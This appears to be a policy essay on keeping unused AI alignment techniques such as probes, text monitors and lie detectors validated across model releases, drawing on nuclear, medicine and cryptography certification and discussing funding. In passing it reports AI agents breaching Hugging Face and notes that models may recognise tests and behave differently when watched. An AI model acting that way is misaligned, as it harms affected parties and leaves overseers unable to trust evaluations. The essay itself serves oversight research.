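The 10% figure is high for any one technique because, even if an accident is fairly likely, most of the stockpile will be irrelevant to it. If there is a 10% chance of an accident each year and only three of the thirty techniques would help, the average technique has a 1% chance of being needed that year. The upkeep per expected use then rises to $19 million, and in the example above a month would have to be worth $3.1 million.

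The owner can store the recipe, data and scoring code for almost nothing without re-testing them, so in most cases maintenance should be compared with this option rather than with rebuilding from nothing. After eight untested releases, the technique in the example would still have a 43% chance of working. If a broken technique takes three months to repair, the expected delay is 0.57 × 3 = 1.7 months, plus a few days for the test. Maintenance then saves 1.7 months per use. At $1.9 million per expected use, each month saved costs about $1.1 million, compared with about $320,000 if the alternative were a six-month rebuild.

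This favours full maintenance only for the few techniques that would help in many kinds of accident, take long to repair and are likely to fail. A text monitor that someone can test and adjust within a week can go without maintenance until it is needed. So can most probes, if the developer would grant access to activations quickly. The choice is harder for training methods. Repairing one could take months, which favours maintenance, but a single test on a leading model could cost more than several years of a monitor's upkeep. Regular tests on open models may be the best compromise.

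These averages don't reflect the risk that stored techniques fail together. A change of architecture or a jump in capability can break many techniques at once, and the same change may cause the accident. The chance that a technique still works when someone needs it could then be well below 43%. An owner who stores most of the stockpile should at least maintain a few techniques that depend on different assumptions.

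### Will AI agents make rebuilding cheap?

If AI agents can soon do most alignment research, a developer might not need a stockpile. It could wait for an accident and then have agents build what it needs in a few days.

Attempting a rebuild with AI agents is already inexpensive. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. According to the April review, this costs about $9,500 for 20 papers, or $475 per paper, including an AI judge. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, an attempt of the same quality would cost between $5 and $19 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the smaller, cheaper models driving it.

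Judging whether an attempt to rebuild a technique succeeded is a bigger problem than paying for the attempt. PaperBench comes with 8,316 grading criteria, more than 400 per paper. A developer rebuilding a lie detector after an accident would have no such list unless the original researchers had stored a good test along with the technique.

Agents seem to be weakest at making that kind of test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none useful. In the same round, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This suggests a stored test will keep its value longer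 than a stored technique, because an agent with a sound test can try many versions of a probe or training method until one passes. The owner would still need to hold back some cases to catch overfitting.

The same division applies to agents that re-test techniques. They can rerun scripts, repair software and refit probes, but they are less dependable at deciding what a result means. *AuditBench*'s investigator, for example, had the relevant evidence and missed it. Much of the $153,000 in staff costs may pay for work that agents can do. If they took over 80% of the staff work at negligible cost, upkeep would fall from $190,000 to about $67,000 a year. AI agents therefore make both maintenance and rebuilding cheaper, and it isn't obvious which cost will fall faster. There is a limit to how far maintenance costs can fall, however, because the runs always use the newest model, and the price decline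 that Epoch AI describes applies to a level of capability that is no longer new.

Forecasts of how soon agents could do the rest differ widely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that AI labour has already about doubled the pace of research without a shortage of computing power, but thinks one could still come later. A shortage would matter most for training methods, because a model must still be trained twice however much labour agents supply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical about agents' abilities in ordinary work. He compares the lengths of tasks that agents complete with an 80% success rate, and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Repairing an alignment technique inside a company's training system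 is more like that internal work than like a benchmark.

Timing would be a problem even with better agents. A developer would be rebuilding its safeguards just after an accident, which its own agents may well have caused. It would then have to rely on the suspect models to build the monitor that checks them, or restrict them and lose the speed that made rebuilding attractive. An older model that the company still trusts could do some of the work, but more slowly. Techniques that people tested before the accident avoid this problem, as do stored tests that the suspect model had no part in writing.

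## How do other fields certify safeguards that sit unused?

Governments have spent decades re-testing things they hope never to use. The United States assesses its nuclear weapons every year without exploding any, and extends the expiry dates of stockpiled medicines that pass new tests. It also works with Canada to validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Most of these modules are in daily use, but they resemble alignment techniques more closely than weapons or medicines do, because the attacks on them and the computers they are used with keep changing.

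### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The last US nuclear test, on September 23, 1992, was the country's 1,030th, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Since then, engineers have had to judge the weapons without the one test that would show directly whether they work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads, pays for the work out of public funds. The yearly procedure is roughly this:

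1. Engineers withdraw sample weapons from the stockpile, take them apart and test the components.
2. They fly some weapons with the nuclear package removed and instruments in its place, as NNSA (2022) describes.
3. They combine the results with computer simulations, which rest on data from the old underground tests and from newer experiments.
4. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command each submit an assessment.

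*50 U.S.C. § 2525* requires the responsible officials to assess every nuclear weapon type each year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. They must also say whether the country needs to resume explosive testing, so every year they reconsider whether the substitute tests are still good enough. By 2022, the laboratory directors had reported for 25 years that resuming explosive testing was unnecessary.

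When engineers find a defect in a nuclear weapon, they investigate its cause, work out its effects and recommend a repair. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, explains in NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* that the laboratories may take an old weapon apart, check each component and replace only those that need it.

A component that barely meets its requirement is less reassuring than one that exceeds it comfortably. In 2001 the laboratories began developing a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which NNSA has since endorsed as its principal way of assessing the weapons. In its simplest form, it calculates

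confidence ratio = M ÷ U,

where M is the margin between the expected performance and the minimum required, and U is the uncertainty in that margin. Suppose that a part has to supply at least 100 units of energy, and engineers expect 130, give or take 15. The ratio is 30 ÷ 15 = 2. If ageing lowers the estimate to 110 and widens the uncertainty to 20, the ratio falls to 0.5. The best estimate still meets the requirement, but nobody should rely on it.

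Estimating U is the hard part. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2006 report by Congress's auditors, points out that only a few of the roughly 1,000 tests were designed to collect data on the uncertainties of a particular part, so scientists have to extrapolate much of what they know from other phenomena. In its 2007 assessment, Sandia used the method to study how the B61 bomb's firing systems and neutron generators age. According to the National Academies, Sandia's managers found it useful for understanding margins but said that much work on uncertainties remained. Those reports are old, and the estimates have presumably improved since.

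### Medicines past their expiry dates

The US began the Shelf-Life Extension Program in 1986 to avoid replacing whole stockpiles of medicines every few years. The Defense Department administers it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests the medicines. FDA's *Expiration Dating Extension* describes it as a fee-for-service programme, so the agencies that hold the medicines pay for the tests.

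*Use of Expired Drugs* explains that each year officials choose valuable medicines that are about to expire, and the FDA tests them in batches to check whether they have stayed stable. If a lot (a quantity made together) passes, it gets a later expiry date, which further tests can extend again. If it fails, its date stays the same and the owner has to replace it.

According to ProPharma Group's (2012) summary of the published analysis, the programme tested 3,005 lots of 122 products and extended 88% of the lots, or about 2,640. *Threats posed by stockpiles of expired pharmaceuticals in low- and middle-income countries* instead gives 88% as the share of products. The difference matters to anyone holding the medicine, because one lot of a drug can pass while another fails.

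The pass rate is not a fair estimate for medicines in general. The programme covers a limited number of carefully selected products stored in controlled environments, according to FDA's *Expiration dates questions and answers*. Even so, a large majority of the lots that reached their printed dates were still good.

### Cryptographic modules

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have jointly run a validation programme for cryptographic modules since 1995. A vendor hires an accredited independent laboratory to test its module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. The vendor pays the laboratory, and NIST charges the laboratory a fee for the review, while Canada charges nothing. Vendors accept this because US federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as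 if it were unencrypted.

A FIPS 140-3 certificate normally lasts five years. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) allows a vendor to renew it for an unchanged module, but the laboratory must rerun a regression suite and confirm that the module meets all current guidance. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists revisions to that guidance in February, April, August and November 2026, so an unchanged module could fail a renewal.

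Some certificates lapse before their expiration date. When NIST withdrew approval for encryption with Triple-DES, an old cipher, modules that still used it under the current standard lost their active status on January 1, 2024. A module can also lose its active status because a module it contains has lost its own.

If the vendor changes the module, the amount of re-testing depends on the kind of change:

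| Change | What the laboratory has to do |
|---|---|
| No effect on security | Confirm this, and test the requirements that the change touches |
| New operating system or processor, same module | Run the full regression suite there and test the algorithms again |
| Repair of a published vulnerability | Test the affected requirements and run a set of regression tests |
| Less than 30% of the security features | Test the affected requirements, run the regression suite and apply all current guidance |
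| More than that | Validate the module from the beginning |

The 30% limit applies separately to each category, such as algorithms, services or self-tests. Changing two security services out of ten counts as 20%. For an urgent repair, the vendor doesn't have to comply with most guidance published since the original validation, so it can fix the flaw without redesigning the rest of the module. atsec's *Zen or the art of FIPS certificate maintenance* notes that under the previous standard, NIST also waived its fee for these repairs to encourage vendors to make them.

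NIST also lets vendors and users move many software modules to a similar platform that no laboratory has tested, as long as they don't change the source code. It makes no statement about whether the modules work correctly there.

When someone reports a flaw, the two governments and the laboratory investigate. They can leave the certificate unchanged, add a warning to it or revoke it. A revoked certificate no longer counts as evidence of compliance. An expired certificate becomes "historical", and each agency may decide whether to accept the risk of continuing to use the module.

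*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that all certificates issued under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, became historical on September 21, 2026. Agencies can keep the certified modules in existing systems but can't use them in new ones. NIST had announced the date years earlier, yet many replacements weren't ready. In July, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, counted more than 500 modules still in testing or review.

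It let cloud companies switch to a different module that already had a new certificate, stay on the historical one, or move early to a replacement still awaiting approval. It told companies that chose either of the last two options to record the choice as an open vulnerability.

Validation can also delay better protection. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, notes that OpenSSL's validated version did not receive a certificate until November 2026, about 19 months later.

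### Where the comparison breaks down

The medicines programme tests whether a drug has changed and assumes that the disease has not. A stockpiled probe has the opposite problem, because its stored weights will be identical in twenty years but the model it was made for will have been replaced long before then. A better medical comparison is an antibiotic that passes every stability test and then fails because the bacteria have become resistant.

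Sampling doesn't transfer well to AI models either. A few tablets can represent a whole batch because the manufacturer made them all together. Successive AI models are not made together, so a technique's success on four of them is weaker evidence about the fifth than four good tablets are about the next one in the bottle.

In both the weapons programme and alignment research, the most informative test may be too dangerous to run. The programme's flight tests use warheads without the nuclear package, much as some alignment experiments give a real model a simulated chance to commit sabotage. But models increasingly recognise tests and could behave differently in them, which a warhead can't do. Weapons scientists also have the results of more than a thousand explosions, and the physics behind those results has not changed since 1992. Alignment researchers have no comparable record of real disasters,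 and no theory that predicts a new model's behaviour well enough to replace a test.

Cryptography avoids most of these problems, but the party that changes a module normally holds its certificate, so it knows when a re-test is due. The owner of a stockpiled technique may have changed nothing, and may learn of a new model only when the model's developer announces it. The closest rule is therefore the one for an unchanged module on a new platform, where nobody vouches for the result unless someone runs the full test suite on that platform.

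### Expiry dates, triggers and margins for alignment techniques

Expiry dates would work well for alignment techniques because a technique that had failed without anyone noticing would still lose its validated status on a set date. The five-year term is too long, though, and it makes more sense to count releases than years. With ten releases a year and the illustrative 90% chance of surviving each one, a technique would have about a 0.5% chance of still working after five years. To keep that chance above 70%, its validation would have to expire after three releases, or less than four months.

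Like the medicines, an alignment technique may still work after it expires. The cryptographic programme's label "historical" fits a technique whose claim is now unsupported, and its label "revoked" fits one whose claim a test has refuted.

Retesting after a change also suits alignment techniques, but the 30% rule doesn't. A neural network has no units that people can count like the services in a cryptographic module, and even light fine-tuning can damage a probe, so any further training is a better trigger for retesting than a percentage. The rule about modules inside other modules would also be worth copying. If a sparse autoencoder fails on a new model, every audit that uses it needs a new test.

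Stated margins may be the most useful import, because published results rarely include them. Take the lie-detecting probe that caught 90% of lies against a requirement of 85%. Its margin is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 test lies, the sampling uncertainty is about 2 points, so the confidence ratio is 2.5. That ratio applies only to the model in the test. Suppose that earlier changes of model had moved the recall of refitted probes by up to 10 points either way. Combining the two uncertainties gives

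U = √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10,

and the ratio for the next model falls to 0.5. A probe with 99% recall would have a margin of 14 points and a ratio of about 1.4. An owner who can't re-test everything could start with the techniques that have the lowest ratios. The 10-point figure is invented, though, and owners could estimate the real one only by keeping records of re-tests over several generations, much as weapons scientists had to go back and work out uncertainties that few of the original tests had measured.

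The slow, independent review is the hardest part to copy. OpenSSL waited 19 months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about fifteen releases in that time, so a certificate could arrive long after the model it described had been replaced. NIST's interim validations, which last two years instead of five and rely more on the laboratory's own work, are a partial remedy. In an alignment version, a testing group could issue a provisional result within days, valid for one model only, and leave the full review for later. Developers would still sometimes have to choose between an expired technique and an untested replacement, most likely just after an accident. Under FedRAMP's advice, they could use either one as long as they recorded it as an open risk.

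## Who pays to maintain techniques no developer uses?

No funder appears to have a budget for keeping unused alignment techniques valid, although by late 2026 funders were spending several times as much on alignment research as two years earlier. Vendors pay to re-test cryptographic modules because federal agencies won't rely on them otherwise, and agencies that stockpile medicines pay to test old stock because they would otherwise have to replace it. The owner of a stockpiled alignment technique has no customers and saves no money by re-testing it.

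### Why upkeep attracts so little money

Suppose maintaining one technique's software, data and test cases costs $150,000 a year. Five developers might need the technique after an accident, and each estimates that having it available is worth $50,000 a year. Together they would gain $250,000, so the work is worth doing. But no single developer would spend $150,000 to gain $50,000, and each would do best if the others paid. The $50,000 is also a guess about an accident that hasn't happened, so a company that wants to save money can easily lower its estimate.

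A probe that nobody runs has no users to report its problems. TransformerLens does have users, and Larson recalls that requests for it to support particular models kept accumulating, which showed its maintainers where it was falling behind.

Researchers have little professional reason to maintain techniques that no developer uses. They can publish a new probe, but will struggle to publish a finding that an old one still works. Other fields also have trouble funding maintenance. In The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data sharing system faces funding cliff*, a researcher who works on a shared data format for neuroscience says that traditional science funding is "not designed for maintaining infrastructure". In OpenRefine's *Funding Opportunities 2025*, the team behind a free data-cleaning tool reports that a single grant now rarely covers a year's costs, and that funders favour AI and "breakthroughs"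 over maintenance. Keeping a stockpiled alignment technique valid is AI work, but it isn't a breakthrough. People who would do the work anyway often can't, because they lack access to the newest closed models.

OpenAI's release of its monitorability tests without a promise of support is a small example. That was reasonable for the accompanying software, which was only an illustration. The more important statement in Guan and colleagues' post is that OpenAI will report monitorability results in future system cards for as long as this kind of monitoring "remains an important layer" of its safety strategy. The company therefore pays for re-testing while it relies on the technique, but its commitment would lapse when the technique joined the stockpile of unused techniques.

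### What each funder pays for now

Philanthropy has the most money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Keeping all thirty techniques in the earlier example ready would cost 30 × $190,000 = $5.7 million a year, or less than 0.6% of that billion. The $5.7 million covers only one company's releases and no retraining of leading models, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of money is not the main obstacle.

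Almost all the money goes to new or larger projects. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These grants come closest to retainers, and Redwood could presumably spend some of its money on re-testing old techniques, but the grants' stated purpose is expansion. The research nonprofit FAR.AI also plans to expand with money several funders committed in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

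Smaller grants have similar aims. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists a 2026 call from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, which offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour. Another 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers grants lasting one to two years. At OpenAI's recent pace, a two-year grant would cover about twenty releases, after which no one would be responsible for maintaining the technique.

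One large grant includes something like maintenance money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the funding of a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. The guaranteed part, $108 million, includes a small budget for grants to others, some of it for "shared community infrastructure that we depend on". That money could help a library such as Inspect, but not a technique that nobody uses, because Resolution would not depend on it.

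Grantmakers' time may be scarcer than their money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Directing $30 million through upkeep grants of $190,000 would take about 158 grants. It would be much easier to fund one maintainer to look after all thirty techniques with a single grant of $5.7 million.

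Government grants have been less predictable. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 20, 2026) announced the first awards from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, and a second round was due to follow. But according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A maintainer who had counted on the second round would have needed to find other funding.

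The Alignment Project's grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, were for advancing alignment research, and there was no separate budget for maintenance. Its in-kind support might be more useful to a stockpile. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the project would offer £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At the earlier estimate of $3,700 in computing per re-test, the credits would pay for well over a thousand re-tests, if they could buy access to the right models.

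Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* with philanthropic donors in October 2023. The fund has raised a little over $10 million in total, which would pay for the thirty techniques for less than two years. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported awards of more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The projects included new monitors for scheming agents and new tests of biological and cyber risks, but none of them maintains existing techniques. The Forum has reserved the remaining money for narrow research projects on urgent bottlenecks.

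Inside the companies, staff maintain the techniques that their employers use. No developer appears to publish a budget for the others.

Public research infrastructure is a better fit because it is meant to keep running. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a $9 million facility at Northeastern University funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers free remote access to models' internal computations, according to the grants database Granted. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models such as Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20b, and users can also load other open models on demand. A technique's owner could refit a probe there, or rerun an old open model to check whether a test has drifted.

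NSF's commitment to the National AI Research Resource, which shares computing, data and models among US researchers, is longer than any of the grants described above. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports a five-year, $35 million agreement, announced on September 1, to keep the resource running after a pilot that had no guaranteed future. But the money pays for operating the resource, so a stockpile's owner would still have to find salaries for the people who run the tests and read the results.

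Much of the remaining upkeep falls to a few individuals. Larson took over TransformerLens in February 2026 because his predecessor needed to step back, and he thanks volunteers for fixing bugs and adding models. Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures, each with its own adapter. It still accepts the old names for parts of a model so that existing code runs, but Larson warns that this takes continuing work and may end with version 4.0. A stored probe recipe would then need rewriting even if nothing were wrong with the probe. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new architectures, which could make the work less dependent on any one person.

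### Could legal duties create the money?

Companies pay for testing when the law requires it. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the most serious risks. These duties concern the developer's own models and the measures it chooses, so a developer can comply without ever testing a technique it doesn't use. The same is true of the voluntary code's rules on repeated evaluation.

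Two parts of the code come closer. It requires the monitorability reports that Constantin described, which give developers a reason to keep testing one technique, and a future version could name others. Under the code, developers should also give independent evaluators adequate free access to their most capable released models, including chains of thought where these exist. The owner of a text monitor could use this access, but the owner of a probe may not be able to, because a developer can provide it through an ordinary interface that doesn't expose activations.

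In the US, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) sets up a formally voluntary arrangement. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. In the earlier example, re-testing one technique with the shared connection took 100 hours, so 30 days would be enough for about seven of the thirty techniques. However, the order is about cyber capabilities and does not mention alignment techniques, and it depends on funding from Congress. The benchmarking is also classified, so even if officials did re-test a stockpiled monitor, its owner might never see the result.

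Outsiders can't check whether the detailed framework goes further. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised it in August but not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

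Agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, look more promising. CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that they allow targeted research and testing after release, and that developers may supply models with fewer safeguards or none. Testing after release would avoid the rush before a launch. A model without safeguards would probably also misbehave more often, so a stored monitor would have more to detect. CAISI could perhaps re-test outside techniques as part of this research, but it has no evident plan or budget to do so.

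The government can put pressure on developers even when their cooperation is nominally voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to remove two Anthropic models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials who can delay a launch could probably also persuade a company to run a few extra tests. But a secret request would be a weak basis for maintaining a stockpile of unused techniques, because the next administration could drop it without anyone noticing.

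### What changed after Heartbleed

Software maintenance had a similar funding problem, which became visible in April 2014 when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys, and had been in released versions for about two years. Much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, yet the project had one full-time developer and typically received about $2,000 a year in donations.

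Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and other companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, and the initiative paid developers to work on OpenSSL and other neglected projects. Governments followed more slowly. The EU began paying for security audits of free software, and in 2022 Germany launched the Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for maintenance directly.

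Competitors agreed to share a modest cost once they could see the risk, which is encouraging. But they already depended on OpenSSL and could fix it after the flaw was discovered. No developer depends on a stockpiled technique, and it is supposed to be ready when a scare comes. Money that arrived after the scare would pay for repairs, probably to the techniques developers had just adopted, and the rest of the stockpile would go unrepaired.

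OpenSSL's maintainers could also work on public code, whereas funding alone doesn't give maintainers access to a closed model. A scare doesn't guarantee lasting support either. According to OpenRefine, the period of large, community-focused grants ended in 2024. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a similar scare, but it appears to have produced no fund for maintaining unused alignment techniques.

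### Four ways to pay

| Form | Who bears the cost | Who controls the result | What could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term retainer | A philanthropist or government | The maintainer | Choosing easy tests to secure a renewal |
| Levy on developers | Developers | The body that spends the levy | Lobbying over what it tests |
| Access in kind | The developer | The developer, who can withdraw access | Softening bad news to keep access |
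| Payment per re-validation | Whoever orders the test | The tester, if the customer can't suppress the report | Competing to be quick or lenient |

A retainer suits maintenance best, because the work never ends and much of it is small repairs that no one could describe in a grant proposal. The funder should ask for a minimum number of re-tests and publish the failures. Otherwise, a maintainer could keep reporting that every technique works, and nobody would find out that one had failed until it was needed in an emergency.

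Philanthropic money isn't necessarily independent of the developers either. Resolution expects large new donations from the OpenAI Foundation, and others after Anthropic's public share offering. Donors whose wealth depends on an AI company might hesitate to pay for tests that could embarrass it.

A levy would spread the cost over the companies whose releases make re-testing necessary. In the thirty-technique example, ten releases a year would share $5.7 million, or $570,000 each. This is roughly 1% of the $50 million to $100 million cost of training a leading model, though most releases probably cost less than a full training run. Charging per release would encourage companies to bundle their updates, and a large update is more likely to break a technique than a small one. A charge based on training compute would avoid this and could exempt small developers, but it would require a law. The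 AI Safety Fund resembles a voluntary levy, and after three years its members have let its funds run down rather than make it permanent.

Access in kind costs the developer little and provides something other funders can't buy. It is also the easiest kind of support to withdraw. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to choose a gentler test, or to call a failure "inconclusive". Access guaranteed by law or by a multi-year contract would weaken this pressure.

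Paying for each re-validation makes the cost of each result clear, but it rewards speed. In the earlier example, re-testing one technique required 67 hours of reading to find runs that had failed for technical reasons. A tester on a flat fee would earn more by skipping this reading, and the customer might not notice. Having a second tester repeat a random tenth of the tests would help, and would add only about 10% to the bill. Upkeep between tests would still need separate funding.

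### Why developers should pay but not judge

Old validations lapse because a developer replaces its model, so it is fair for the developer to pay for new ones. The developer would also be among those who benefit most from the techniques after an accident, and only it can supply the model's activations or retrain the model. The cost is manageable, since OpenAI's single contribution to the Alignment Project would have paid for more than a year's upkeep of the thirty techniques.

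The best objection to making developers pay is that the money might do more good elsewhere. A safety team that has to spend $5.7 million on unused techniques may spend less on improving the monitors it runs every day. This is a good reason to maintain only a small number of unused techniques and to fund them separately from the safety team's budget. But it doesn't justify leaving the cost to outsiders, who can't do some of the work however much they spend.

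Judging the results is different, because a developer has a stake in them. If a technique is slow or makes the model less useful, a finding that it no longer works gives the company a respectable reason not to adopt it. After an accident, the same company may want a finding that some cheap technique still works, so that it can resume selling its product. This bias is hard to correct for because it can run in either direction. The technique's inventors are also biased, since they want it to pass.

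Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are paid can greatly affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had their work checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Checks on the testers of alignment techniques may be less effective, because it is harder to establish whether a technique works than how much a factory pollutes. But a levy could easily pay for assigning testers at random.

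Government testers could have conflicts of interest too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the US framework because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for the most capable models and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts limit what other work they can do, so they don't rely on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities. These centres could also re-test alignment techniques, but they would need permission to publish the results, and their staff would have to learn methods that few people outside the AI companies have used.

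An independent judge can assess a model without taking possession of it. The developer could run the tests on its own computers while the judge sets the pass mark in advance, supplies unpublished cases and receives the raw outputs. The judge would also need to visit occasionally to confirm that the developer had tested the model it sells. A philanthropic funder could start now by paying a maintainer to run the tests on open models, which needs no one's permission, and then ask developers to run the same tests on their closed models.
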